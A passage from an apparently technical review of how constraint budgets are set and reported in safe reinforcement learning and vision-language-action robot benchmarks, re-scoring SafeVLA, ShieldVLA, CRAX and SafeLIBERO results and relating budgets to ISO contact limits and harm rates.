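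Re-scoring the published averages at a budget of 27 shows how much the choice of budget matters across all 24 combinations of task and difficulty level. CRPO, one of the methods in the table, alternates between updates that raise reward and updates that reduce cost.

| Method | Wins at 25 | Wins at 27 | Safe at 25 | Safe at 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 7 | 17 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 6 | 20 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
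| CRPO | 3 | 5 | 14 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| PPOLag | 2 | 1 | 23 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| PPOPID | 1 | 1 | 19 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

Raising the budget by 8% changes the winner on four of the 24 tasks. P3O still ranks first, so the main result holds, but CRPO goes from one of the less safe constrained methods to one that fails only on Humanoid Velocity. Lowering the budget slightly would change the results more. FOCOPS's six wins at a budget of 25 all have costs between 24.0 and 24.6, so it would have none at 23.5. This is little evidence against FOCOPS, which was set to target 25 and would presumably have had lower costs with a lower target, but it does show that counting wins favors methods whose costs fall just under the budget.

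Some of the wins also mean little. On the hardest level of Spider Lift, P3O wins with a reward of 0.1, while the other safe methods have rewards of 0.0 and unconstrained PPO has 15.6. PPO, which ignores cost, wins two of the 24 because its cost happens to be under 25.

### Does a shared number make results comparable?

The usual defence of an inherited limit is that if everyone uses the same number, such as 25, readers can compare a new method's results with older ones. This is a real benefit, and CRAX contains a good example. To check their new simulator, Tomilin and colleagues trained the Lagrangian method on a four-legged robot with a speed limit, once in CRAX and once in Safety-Gymnasium with the OmniSafe software. Both runs used a budget of 25, and in both the reward ended near 3,000 and the cost hovered around 25. If the budgets had differed, a difference in reward would have been much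 harder to interpret.

The comparison worked because the robot, speed limit and episode length matched as well as the budget, with CRAX episodes set to 1,000 steps. On other tasks, CRAX is deliberately harder than the original, with denser hazards of mixed shapes and sizes, and the paper warns that scores there are not comparable with published Safety-Gymnasium results. The budget for those tasks is still 25. Keeping the same budget when the cost function, hazards and episode length change makes results look more comparable than they are.

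Comparability also has nothing to do with harm. Had Ray and colleagues picked 40 in 2019, the same argument would now support 40.

### Limits that follow the difficulty of the task

In HASARD, Tomilin and colleagues explain that they set each task's default budget empirically, so that it would be a substantial challenge but leave some margin for error. Li and colleagues' 2026 paper on preference-based constraints similarly scales the limit to each task's difficulty. The aim is an informative test, because a benchmark cannot distinguish between methods if they all pass or all fail.

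This is a good reason for a benchmark, and the uniform limit of 25 shows what happens without it. In Ji and colleagues' Safety-Gymnasium results, the budget as a share of unconstrained PPO's cost varies enormously:

| Task | Cost of unconstrained PPO | 25 as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| DoggoPush1 | 32.7 | 76% |
| PointGoal1 | 48.2 | 52% |
| CarButton1 | 398.8 | 6% |
| HumanoidVel | 959.8 | 3% |

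A designer could even out the difficulty by setting each limit at a fixed fraction of the unconstrained cost. If the fraction were one half, the budget would be about 16 on DoggoPush1 and 480 on HumanoidVel. CRAX sets its speed limits this way, but not its budget. Its three difficulty levels limit the robot to 100%, 75% and 50% of the speed of an unconstrained agent with the same body type. For the humanoid, the limits are 1.41, 1.06 and 0.71 metres per second.

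Such limits are odd as safety standards, however, because they can be looser where the danger is greater. A harder task usually has more hazards or faster ones, yet the robot may violate the constraint more often. A robot that naturally runs faster gets a higher speed limit, although a faster robot of the same weight hits harder. In CRAX, the speed limit on the easiest level is 2.34 metres per second for the two-legged walker and 1.41 for the humanoid.

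Once training methods improve enough to meet a limit easily, a benchmark designer who wants a challenge has to lower it. But better methods do not change how much harm people will tolerate from a robot.

Stating a limit in physical units doesn't justify it by itself. Ji and colleagues include a robotic hand task in which one finger joint can move 20 degrees to either side and incurs cost beyond 10 degrees. Unlike a hazard circle on the floor, a joint angle can be measured on a real hand. But the 10-degree limit reflects a danger only if something bad happens to the hand, or to what it holds, beyond that angle, and Ji and colleagues don't name any such event.

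One result in CRAX might look like an argument for 25 in particular. Tomilin and colleagues retrained PPOLag at budgets of 15, 25 and 35 and found that going down from 25 to 15 lost considerably more reward than going up from 25 to 35 gained. A designer could take 25 as the point where a looser limit stops being worthwhile. But theory predicts the same pattern around any budget. Let $f(d)$ be the highest reward that any policy can achieve with an average cost of at most $d$. Someone with one optimal policy for 15 and another for 35 can toss a coin before each rollout to decide which one to run. The average cost is then at most 25 and the average reward is halfway between the two, so

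$$f(25)\ge\tfrac12 f(15)+\tfrac12 f(35),\qquad\text{or}\qquad f(25)-f(15)\ge f(35)-f(25).$$

The same argument works for 40, 50 and 60. Trained policies are not optimal, so they may not follow the rule exactly, but one should expect the loss below the default to be larger than the gain above it, wherever the default is set.

### Stricter limits and several limits

Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR with limits of 10 and 5 to imitate safety-critical applications. This reason is at least related to how the robot would be used, but it only supports a limit lower than earlier budgets such as 20 or 40, not 10 in particular. A limit of 10 steps in a hazard circle per rollout is far too high if each step stands for contact with a person, but it may be needlessly strict if each step stands for driving over a painted line.

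In DSRL, Liu and colleagues instead tested each method at three budgets: 20, 40 and 80. This covers a wider range of possible requirements and makes a method's ranking less likely to depend on the choice of a single budget. But someone still had to choose the range, and these three values are no more based on harm than 25 is. A reader who knows how much harm is tolerable is more likely to find a relevant result with three budgets than with one, provided the study reports each budget separately.

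### A budget of zero

A limit of zero avoids much of this. If costs cannot be negative, the average cost is zero only when the chance of any violation is zero. Zero limits on the average, the worst 10% of episodes and the discounted sum are therefore equivalent, and the episode length and the size of the cost unit no longer matter. A limit of zero is also easy to interpret in terms of harm, because it rules out every event that the cost function counts.

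Learned policies seldom achieve zero violations. Zhao and colleagues used a threshold of zero in GUARD, a 2023 benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, and report that their algorithms rarely met it. FISOR, which also aims for zero, still incurred some cost on every car task.

Lagrangian methods have trouble with a budget of $d=0$ partly because the multiplier falls only when cost drops below the budget, which cannot happen at zero. Each violation therefore raises the multiplier permanently, and in a long training run the penalty may grow until the policy stops attempting the task.

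Every method can also fail under a zero limit. The evaluator then has to rank the methods by the size of their violations, and so must again decide how much a violation matters. Cost cannot be normalized by dividing it by the limit, because the limit is zero.

Outside constrained reinforcement learning, roboticists routinely use limits of zero. Planners for robot arms accept only collision-free paths. The BARN Challenge, a navigation competition in which small wheeled robots drive through cluttered obstacle courses, gives no credit for a run with a collision. Such rules are practical because collisions are easy to identify and a good conventional planner can usually avoid them. They are much harder to apply to a robot that has to push, grasp or press things, because the designer must decide which contacts are part of the task.

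The meaning of a zero-cost limit also depends on which events the cost function counts. Zero cost is stricter than zero harm if the function counts entering a wide safety margin around an obstacle, and weaker if it leaves out something dangerous. HASARD designs its tasks so that the agent can always avoid cost, which makes zero a fair limit there.

### Limits that start from pain

Engineers can trace some limits in industrial robotics back to harm. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in 2016, gives maximum pressures and forces on different parts of the body for robots that share a workspace with people and may touch them. The pressure limits come from experiments in which researchers pressed a probe against volunteers until the volunteers began to feel pain. In 2025, ISO revised its main standard for industrial robots,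 ISO 10218, to include the material on contact limits.

The limits distinguish clamping contact, in which the robot traps part of the body against something, from transient contact, in which the person can recoil. For the chest, the 2016 specification allows a force of 140 newtons in clamping contact and 280 newtons in transient contact. The separate pressure limit can be stricter than the force limit when a sharp edge concentrates force on a small area.

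An engineer can convert the force limit into a speed limit. The specification treats the body part as a spring with stiffness $k$, so a force $F$ corresponds to a stored energy of $F^2/2k$. Setting this equal to the kinetic energy of the impact gives

$$v_{\max}=\frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}},\qquad \frac{1}{\mu}=\frac{1}{m_H}+\frac{1}{m_R},$$

where $m_H$ is the effective mass of the body part and $m_R$ that of the moving robot. For the chest, the specification uses a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a mass of 40 kilograms. If the robot's effective mass is 15 kilograms, $\mu$ is about 10.9 kilograms, and the highest permitted speed for a brief impact is $280/\sqrt{10.9\times 25{,}000}$, or about 0.54 metres per second.

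Someone could challenge any step of this calculation, for example by arguing that pain is too strict a criterion or that the spring model is too simple, and then work out how a different assumption would change the speed. CRAX's limit of 0.71 metres per second for the humanoid on the hardest level is also a speed limit, and of similar size, but it was set by halving the speed of another simulated agent, so it would have been higher if that agent had learned to run faster.

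The contact limits set the severity at which a single contact becomes unacceptable, and they apply to every contact. In a CMDP, they help define the per-step cost $c_t$ but don't provide the cost budget $d$, which would have to come from a judgement about how often contacts may exceed the limits.

### From a tolerable rate to a budget

Functional safety engineering limits how often protective systems may fail dangerously. A typical protective system stops a robot arm when a person steps through a light barrier. ISO 13849, a standard for machine control systems, groups these protective functions into performance levels by their rate of dangerous failures. Level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, allows an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers choose the level by considering how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the danger,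 and whether they could avoid it.

These failure rates are for the protective system, so they don't apply directly to a learned policy. But similar reasoning can lead to a budget. If a company will accept one painful bump in 10,000 hours of operation, and a rollout lasts one minute, the tolerable rate is one bump per 600,000 rollouts.

To turn this into a budget for recorded cost, the company needs more information. Let $r$ be the tolerable number of harmful events per hour, $h$ the length of a rollout in hours, $k$ the average cost that the benchmark charges for one violation, and $q$ the probability that a violation causes the harmful event. A policy with an average cost of $d$ has $d/k$ violations per rollout and $qd/k$ harmful events. Setting the latter equal to $rh$ gives

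$$d=\frac{r\,h\,k}{q}.$$

If every violation is a bump and costs 1, the budget is 1/600,000, or about 0.0000017. If a violation lasts 20 steps on average and one in a thousand leads to a bump, the budget is about 0.033. A budget of 25 would require $k/q$ to be 15 million, for example if each violation lasted 15 steps and one in a million led to a bump.

That could be reasonable if, for example, a hazard circle marked the area within two metres of a person, since a robot might well enter it a million times without touching anyone. A limit of 25 may therefore be much too loose or unnecessarily strict, and nobody can tell which without values for $k$ and $q$.

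Simulated benchmarks can supply $k$, because they record every violation, but they cannot supply $q$. According to Ray and colleagues, the elements of Safety Gym are inspired by practical safety problems in robotics but do not simulate them exactly. The hazards are circles without physical substance, so there is no force to compare with a pain threshold and no body part for it to act on. The benchmark also doesn't estimate how often a real robot would encounter such a hazard. It places objects at random to test whether a policy generalizes, whereas the rate of dangerous encounters in a real warehouse would depend on how crowded it is with people.

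Time is less of an obstacle, at least when a benchmark publishes its step length. A Point robot in CRAX acts every 0.008 seconds, so the usual episode of 1,000 steps lasts 8 seconds, and a minute takes 7,500 steps. A budget for one-minute rollouts would have to be rescaled before it could be compared with the limit of 25.

The amount of testing is manageable too, as long as it takes place in simulation. By the rule of three, an evaluator would need about 1.8 million one-minute rollouts without an event to support a rate of one event in 600,000. A physical robot would take 30,000 hours, or almost three and a half years of continuous running. CRAX simulates around a million steps per second on this robot's navigation task, so the same number of rollouts would take a little under four hours, though they would give a precise estimate only of how often the robot enters circles on a floor.

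Ji and colleagues acknowledge that Safety-Gymnasium doesn't fully cover constraints that concern people working alongside robots, and that its results may transfer only to a limited extent to complex safety-critical applications. To derive a budget from harm, a designer would therefore have to start with the application, decide which contacts, speeds or forces count as violations, estimate how often each leads to injury, and only then choose $d$.

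### What an arbitrary limit is good for

An arbitrary limit is enough for some purposes. A researcher testing whether a training method can hold cost at a requested level can set the limit to 25, or to almost any other number that ordinary training would exceed. Similarly, someone can test a thermostat by setting it to 20 degrees and checking whether the room reaches 20 degrees, without deciding what room temperature is ideal.

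In CRAX, PPOLag stayed close to the budget of 25 under most training settings, and it adapted to budgets of 15 and 35 when Tomilin and colleagues retrained it. These results support the claim that a designer can steer the method towards a chosen limit, whether or not 25 has any significance for safety. Supporting that claim requires testing more than one limit, because a method could be well tuned for 25 and perform poorly at other values. The offline methods that failed to adapt to a tighter limit show that this is a realistic worry.

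A fixed limit also makes it harder for researchers to decide which method wins by choosing the budget after they see the results. If the whole field has used 25 since 2019, a researcher who reports results at 31 has to explain why. An arbitrary number that everyone adopted in advance protects against this better than a well-reasoned number that each research group derives for itself.

Arbitrary choices other than the budget can also affect a ranking. On Point Push, Tomilin and colleagues lowered PPO's clip range, which limits how far each update can change the policy, from its default of 0.3 to 0.1. The rewards of PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put all three ahead of FOCOPS. P3O's cost was slightly over the limit at 25.9, but PPOLag's was under it at 24.9. An evaluator who used the default clip range would have picked the wrong winner, even with a well-justified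 budget.

The defence fails when a verdict is used outside the setting in which it was made. "Safe at 25" is a reasonable label in a table of algorithms that all trained and ran on the same task. It misleads when a company or a journalist reads "safe" without the number, or when a designer copies 25 into a new task with different costs and episode length. A benchmark could reduce this risk by calling such policies "within budget" and stating that the budget is a convention. HASARD includes one sentence on how its designers set their defaults, which explains more about what its verdicts mean than seven years of papers have explained about 25.

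## Which budgets are used for vision-language-action policies?

Studies of VLA policies set much smaller budgets than 25 and use them mainly for training. They usually compare policies by how much cost fell or by the share of rollouts without a collision. Those comparisons still depend on a limit, which may be part of the definition of a collision or the boundary of a learned safe region.

### SafeVLA: a fifth of the baseline's cost

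Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, fine-tuned SPOC, a VLA policy that had learned household tasks by imitation, with a Lagrangian method. Their test environment, Safety-CHORES, puts a simulated mobile robot with an arm into furnished homes. The robot has to find an object (ObjNav), pick one up (PickUp) or do both (Fetch). The policy's objective is that of a CMDP, with a separate limit for each constraint:

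$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\gamma^t c_i(s_t,a_t)\right]\le b_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,m$$

Here $b_i$ corresponds to $d$. The five constraints cover getting stuck or colliding in tight corners, hitting an obstacle that has left the camera's view, damaging fragile things near the target, knocking down precariously placed objects, and touching dangerous equipment such as a hot stove. Each violation has a cost of 1.

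Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 20% of the cost that FLaRe reached by the end of its training. FLaRe also starts from imitation-trained policies, but trains only for task success. Its final cost on ObjNav was 11.5982, which makes the limit about 2.32. They say this approach is common practice and avoids arbitrary absolute values, though Safety-Gymnasium, one of the works they cite for it, used a fixed limit of 25 in its tests. They also retrained the policy with limits of 10% and 50%, or about 1.16 and 5.80, and found that stricter limits gave lower costs. They chose 20% as a balance because 10% might slightly reduce task success, and did not compare the limits with any estimate of harm.

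In the results below, SafeVLA refers to the trained policy, as it does in later papers. The limits for PickUp and Fetch are estimates from applying the 20% rule to FLaRe's test costs.

| Task | SafeVLA: success / cost | FLaRe: success / cost | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObjNav | 0.865 / 1.854 | 0.822 / 12.356 | 2.32 |
| PickUp | 0.928 / 0.372 | 0.912 / 7.076 | about 1.4 |
| Fetch | 0.637 / 8.084 | 0.605 / 43.364 | about 8.7 |

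SafeVLA appears to meet the limit on all three tasks, but Fetch is uncertain because another table in the same paper lists its Fetch cost as 8.984, which would be slightly above the limit.

The paper's main claim, that cost fell by 83.58% compared with FLaRe, does not depend on these limits. That figure matches the fall in the three tasks' costs added together, so Fetch counts for far more than the other two. Zhang and colleagues do compare cost with the limit in their ObjNav training curves, where cost falls below the limit within about a million steps and stays there. They also use the limit to compare the Lagrangian method with fixed penalties.

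The policy exceeded its training limit of 2.32 in all four tests with altered scenes, though it would have passed all four at the looser limit of 5.80. Its ObjNav cost was between 2.49 and 3.21 after changes to the colours, lighting or materials, or to all three together. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safety benefits largely survive these changes, which is fair given that FLaRe's cost was 12.4 in unchanged scenes.

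### One limit for five kinds of violation

The objective allows five limits, but the training algorithm adds the five costs together and compares the sum with a single limit. A policy can therefore make up for more violations of one kind with fewer of another. A breakdown by constraint, from a test with slightly different totals, makes it possible to check whether this happened:

| Constraint | FLaRe's cost | 20% of it | SafeVLA's cost | Within 20%? |
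|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 7.790 | 1.558 | 0.535 | yes |
| Blind spots | 3.730 | 0.746 | 1.090 | no |
| Dangerous equipment | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.065 | no |
| Fragile collections | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.025 | yes |
| Precarious objects | 0.220 | 0.044 | 0.055 | no |
| Sum | 12.010 | 2.402 | 1.770 | yes |

SafeVLA passes comfortably on the sum but would fail three of five separate limits set by the same 20% rule. Most of its improvement comes from corners and blind spots, which account for 96% of FLaRe's cost. It touched dangerous equipment more often than FLaRe did, even though Zhang and colleagues describe substantial reductions in every category. (The description is correct for a comparison with SPOC, whose cost for dangerous equipment was 0.218.)

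The difference on dangerous equipment may be due to chance. If the test had 200 episodes, which is consistent with the rounded figures, the costs correspond to 4 violations for FLaRe and 13 for SafeVLA. The policy also wasn't trained to meet five separate limits, and might have learned to meet them if it had been. But a designer who cares more about stoves than door frames cannot rely on the combined verdict. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments would need costs weighted by severity, and say they kept costs at 0 or 1 because severity depends on the setting.

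### SafeDojo: a budget for predicted contact

*SafeDojo* trains a robot arm's policy inside a video world model, a network that predicts what the camera would show after a series of movements. A second network predicts the probability of touching an obstacle at each step. Training therefore causes no real collisions, but the safety cost it uses is predicted rather than measured.

The formal constraint limits the discounted sum, but the algorithm instead limits the average of the 16 highest contact probabilities in the rollout. It sets $d=0.2$, and the description of the method doesn't explain why. If the network predicts certain contact on three steps and none on the others, the average is 3/16, or about 0.19, and the rollout is within the budget. A fourth such step raises the average to 0.25, which is over the budget. A rollout with a contact probability of 0.2 on each of 200 steps meets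 the limit exactly, although contact is expected on 40 of those steps. Its discounted sum would be about 17 with a discount factor of 0.99.

The finished policy's average predicted cost was 0.101, about half the budget. *SafeDojo* therefore compares a policy with $d$, but only on predicted cost, and states that this doesn't establish that the policy would meet the original constraint in deployment.

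The starting value of the Lagrange multiplier may matter as much as the budget $d$. Training lasts only 20 to 100 policy updates, and each one changes the multiplier by 0.05 times the difference between average cost and $d$. At the same costs, lowering $d$ from 0.2 to 0.1 would therefore leave the multiplier 0.1 higher after 20 updates and 0.5 higher after 100. In a test on one task, starting the multiplier at 0.1, 0.2 or 0.6 gave collision-free success rates of 38%, 58% and 26%, an effect that a study varying only the budget could easily miss.

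### What replaces a budget in ShieldVLA

*ShieldVLA* criticises Lagrangian methods such as SafeVLA's for limiting only expected total cost, which makes the constraint soft and allows occasional critical violations. It instead learns which situations the robot can still get out of safely. Its safety margin $\ell$ is positive in a safe state and negative during a violation. A safety critic network estimates the lowest margin the robot would reach from its current state if it acted as safely as possible. Training optimises only for reward when this estimate is above a threshold $\delta$, and only for safer actions otherwise.

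The algorithm still has a cost budget, $c_{\max}$, that somebody must choose. When the average episode cost exceeds it, training pushes harder towards safety in the states that the critic has flagged. Unlike in SafeVLA, the budget does not penalise behaviour in states judged safe.

On a simulated car that steers around obstacles, raising the threshold $\delta$ from 0 to 0.15 reduced the average cost from 4.24 to 0.08. The success rate was highest at $\delta = 0.05$, at 46% of episodes, and fell to 41% at 0.15. According to the paper, $\delta$ will probably need to be tuned again on a physical robot.

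Another threshold is harder to notice. In most of the tasks, ShieldVLA has no direct measurement of the margin, so a model that interprets images rates how dangerous each camera frame looks. A logistic regression converts this rating $\rho$ into the probability that the frame comes from an unsafe episode, $\sigma(a\rho+b)$, and the margin is $-(a\rho+b)$. The margin is therefore zero exactly where the predicted probability is 50%. A designer who wanted to treat a frame as unsafe from a probability of 10% would have to require a margin of at least $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. (The regression gives safe and unsafe frames equal weight, so these are not the probabilities in actual use.)

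*ShieldVLA* doesn't judge policies against a cost budget. It reports average cost and a success rate that counts an episode as a success only if it has no violations. This success rate can be much lower than the usual one. SafeVLA's success rate on ObjNav is 0.865 in its own paper but 0.59 on the corresponding task in *ShieldVLA*, although its average cost is almost the same in both (1.85 and 1.82). The stricter definition probably explains much of the gap, but the tests may also differ in other ways.

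### A constraint at run time

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, leave the policy as it is and correct its movements while the robot runs. Their system, AEGIS, identifies the most critical obstacle in the camera image and fits an ellipsoid around it, with another around the robot's gripper. The function $h$ gives the distance between the two. At each step, AEGIS looks for the movement closest to the policy's own choice that satisfies

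$$\dot h\ge -10\,h,$$

so the gripper has to approach more slowly as the distance shrinks. If $h$ starts above zero and this condition always holds, $h$ never becomes negative.

The method has no cumulative budget, but its boundary $h=0$ depends on the ellipsoids. Hu and colleagues give the gripper's ellipsoid a fixed size and discard the 20% of measured obstacle points farthest from the obstacle's centre before fitting its ellipsoid. This removes stray measurements but can also cut off part of the object. Their proof that the gripper never touches the obstacle assumes that both ellipsoids fully enclose what they represent, so the guarantee may not hold after trimming. The factor of 10 is also a choice. With this factor, if the gripper's top speed is 0.2 metres per second, as the simulator settings suggest, a gripper moving straight at the obstacle would have to slow down only in the last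 two centimetres.

Hu and colleagues test AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, a benchmark they built by adding obstacles to 16 tabletop tasks. The obstacles are near the target object at Level I and in the robot's path at Level II. They report the share of episodes without a collision, the share in which the robot completes the task, and the average number of steps. When the policy controlled only the gripper's position, AEGIS raised the collision-free share from 18.7% to 77.9% and task success from 50.9% to 68.1%. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to errors in recognising and locating obstacles, and to parts of the arm that AEGIS doesn't protect.

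The gain in success does not carry over to every policy. When *SafeDojo* tested AEGIS on a different VLA policy, task success at Level I fell from 52% to 32%. Hu and colleagues suggest a possible cause, which is that avoiding an obstacle can take the arm into positions that were rare in the policy's training data, where it may behave erratically.

### Recent benchmarks allow no collisions

SafeLIBERO uses a budget of zero, although nobody writes it as $d=0$. It reports the share of rollouts without a collision, which is the pass rate at a budget of zero if each collision counts as one unit of cost. The benchmark doesn't set a minimum share of rollouts that must pass, so it doesn't classify policies as safe or unsafe.

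What counts as a collision, and what happens after one, can still change the comparison. Pham (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, tests robots that follow spoken-style route directions under two rules. "Sliding", the common practice, lets the robot continue its route after it hits something, while "blocking" stops its forward movement. Pham adds a guard that intervenes before predicted collisions. With blocking, the guard raised success by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points across five robot policies. With sliding, it left success unchanged but raised the share of successes without a collision by 4.1 to 12.4 points. Avoiding collisions therefore looks more useful for the task under blocking than under sliding, although the threshold is zero in both cases.

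*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) calculates a margin for each kind of hazard, for example the permitted contact force minus the measured force, and applies two thresholds to it. A negative margin is a violation, and a margin between zero and a small positive value $\epsilon_k$ is a warning. Cost starts to accumulate in the warning zone and grows as the margin shrinks. A budget of zero would therefore also require the robot to stay out of the warning zone, whose width depends on $\epsilon_k$.

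### Does the best VLA policy change with the budget?

Re-scoring SafeVLA's main results at budgets of 2.32, 10 and 25 doesn't change which policy ranks first. The comparison below leaves out two versions of SPOC that received information a real robot would not have. FLaRe-RS subtracts cost from reward, and Poliformer learns to navigate through reinforcement learning alone.

| Task | Budget 2.32 | Budget 10 | Budget 25 |
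|---|---|---|---|
| ObjNav: first | SafeVLA | SafeVLA | SafeVLA |
| ObjNav: second | none passes | Poliformer | FLaRe |
| PickUp: first | SafeVLA | SafeVLA | SafeVLA |
| PickUp: second | none passes | FLaRe-RS | FLaRe-RS |
| Fetch: first | none passes | SafeVLA | SafeVLA |
| Fetch: second | none passes | none passes | FLaRe-RS |

On these figures, SafeVLA has the highest success and the lowest cost on every task, so no budget would rank another tested policy above it. The conclusion that it is the best of the tested policies therefore does not depend on the 20% rule.

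The choice of budget matters more in a comparison of two versions of ShieldVLA, one trained on the graded danger ratings and the other only on whether a collision occurred. On a navigation task with a small wheeled robot, the collision-only version has a success rate of 0.31 and a cost of 2.80, compared with 0.54 and 6.90 for the graded version. Only the collision-only version meets budgets from 2.80 up to 6.90. Both versions meet budgets of 6.90 or more, where the graded version wins on success rate. The winner also changes on two of the other three tasks, at budgets of 3.50 and 7.14.

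Success in *ShieldVLA* requires zero violations, so all the cost behind these reversals must come from unsuccessful episodes. On the wheeled robot's task, the average cost of an unsuccessful episode is about 15 for the graded version and 4 for the other. The graded version completes more tasks without violations, but a limit on average cost penalises it for the higher cost of its failures.

SafeLIBERO results include success rates with no limit on collisions and with a budget of zero, where any collision counts as failure. At Level I, *SafeDojo* has the highest average success under both conditions, with 64.5% under no limit and 53.25% under a zero budget. On the Goal tasks, however, WMPO, a method with no safety constraint, leads with 85.5% under no limit, while SafeVLA leads with 79.5% under a zero budget. At Level II, *SafeDojo* has the highest average success under a zero budget, with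 49.62% to SafeVLA's 49.50%, a difference of one episode if the test had the usual 800.

Success and collision rates can sometimes show that the choice of budget reverses a ranking, even when they are reported separately. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) compares its own method with AEGIS. On one Level I task from the Object group, AEGIS avoids collisions in 78% of episodes and completes the task in 74%. At least 52% of its episodes are therefore both successful and collision-free. The new method completes the task in 96% of episodes but avoids collisions in only 46%, so at most 46% can be both. AEGIS therefore ranks higher if the budget allows no collisions, although the new method ranks higher if collisions are ignored. This task is an extreme case, and the new method has the better average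 on both measures over the eight Object scenarios.

### When a policy cannot refuse

All these results also depend on which instructions the test contains. Suppose someone tells a robot to heat a sealed metal can in a microwave. The robot should refuse and stay still, which usually incurs no cost, so the idle policy acts correctly here. A policy that cannot refuse will try to carry out the instruction or do something else.

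*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) tested six VLA policies on one layout and found that none stayed still when the instruction was empty. With empty, neutral or nonsense instructions, five of them completed some task in 30.5% to 94% of episodes, depending on the policy and the instruction. Two also completed tasks in 61% to 73% of episodes when the instruction was neutral, named an absent object or asked for an impossible action. The tests did not measure safety cost, but the results suggest that such policies would not reliably refuse a harmful request.

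The effect on a budget is easy to calculate. If a share $q$ of the test's instructions is unsafe, and the policy's average cost is $C_0$ on ordinary instructions and $C_1$ on unsafe ones, its overall average is

$$J_C=(1-q)\,C_0+q\,C_1.$$

When $C_0\le d<C_1$, the policy passes only if the share of unsafe instructions, $q$, is at most $(d-C_0)/(C_1-C_0)$. If every unsafe instruction leads to a cost above the budget $d$, at most a share $1-q$ of rollouts can pass. With 10% unsafe instructions, the policy then cannot reach a required pass rate of 95%, however well it handles the rest.

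Zhang and colleagues come closest to providing numbers for this. They tested three policies on tasks that were almost impossible to complete, with new goals and unfamiliar instructions. The average cost was 71.68 for FLaRe, 14.63 for SPOC and 2.20 for SafeVLA. The instructions were not necessarily harmful, but they show what each policy does when it cannot succeed. Mixing these results with the ordinary ObjNav costs gives:

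| Share of impossible tasks | FLaRe | SPOC | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.4 | 13.5 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 18.3 | 13.6 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 42.0 | 14.1 | 2.0 |

FLaRe would meet a budget of 25 only if at most about 21% of the tasks were impossible. SafeVLA would meet its own limit of 2.32 with any mix of ordinary and impossible tasks. FLaRe's average cost is lower than SPOC's on ordinary tasks, but SPOC's is lower once about 2% of the tasks are impossible. A small change in the instructions can therefore reverse which policy has the lower average cost, which changing the budget cannot do.

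The mix would also change a budget set by the 20% rule. On the impossible tasks alone, 20% of FLaRe's cost is about 14.3, six times the ObjNav limit. A baseline that behaves worse on such tasks would therefore give every other policy a looser limit.

If a policy refuses unsafe instructions, adding them to a test can make the test easier to pass. Suppose a policy's average cost is 30 on ordinary instructions and zero on unsafe ones, because it stays still when given those. With a budget of 25, it fails on ordinary instructions alone. If 20% of the instructions are unsafe, its average cost drops to 24 and it passes, even though it behaves no more safely on ordinary instructions.

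SafeVLA has no separate way to refuse a task, but it learned to show some restraint on impossible tasks, where it often mostly stopped moving after a limited search. Policies that output continuous arm movements usually need outside help to refuse. *HazardArena* (2026) adds a separate judge that can replace the policy's movement with a command to hold still and, optionally, open the gripper. The judge intervenes mainly before the robot has committed to the dangerous part of the task, because stopping later can be physically unstable.

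Even when testing whether a policy refuses, the evaluator has to choose what counts as unsafe. SmolVLA, one of the six policies tested without an instruction, completed a task in 2.5% of episodes but moved to the stove in 99%. Its average cost is 0.025 if each completed task has a cost of 1, and 0.99 if each approach to the stove does. At a budget of 0.1, the same rollouts pass under the first cost function and fail under the second.

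## How can results be reported without relying on one budget?

An evaluator uses the budget $d$ only at the end, to compare it with the recorded costs, whatever events the cost function counts. An evaluator who keeps the cost of every rollout can therefore report results at any budget. They can plot how the pass rate, the successes within the budget, or the best available reward changes with the budget, or give results at a few budgets in a short table.

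An invented test shows how each works. Policies A and B each control a delivery robot for ten rollouts of 1,000 steps. The robot has to carry five parcels across a floor with hazard circles. Its reward is the number of parcels it delivers, a rollout succeeds if it delivers all five, and each step inside a circle costs 1. In order of cost, the rollouts are:

| Rollout | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
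|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 35 | 50 | 60 | 16 |
| A: parcels | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3.5 |
| B: cost | 12 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 28 | 31 | 20 |
| B: parcels | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4.7 |

A has the lower average cost, but its three worst rollouts each cost more than any of B's. A succeeds in five rollouts and B in eight. Ten rollouts per policy are too few for a reliable comparison, because a 95% confidence band would extend 43 percentage points on either side of each pass-rate curve, but they make the example easy to check by hand.

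### The cost distribution curve

If $C_i$ is the cost of rollout $i$, the measured pass rate at $d$ is

$$\hat F(d)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[C_i\le d],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not. The curve starts at zero and steps up by $1/n$ at each rollout's cost. The table lists every step, and each row applies until the next budget. Its last two columns count only the rollouts that also succeeded.

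| Budget from | A within | B within | A succeeds within | B succeeds within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 1 | 40% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| 8 | 70% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| 12 | 70% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| 14 | 70% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| 15 | 70% | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| 16 | 70% | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| 18 | 70% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 20 | 70% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
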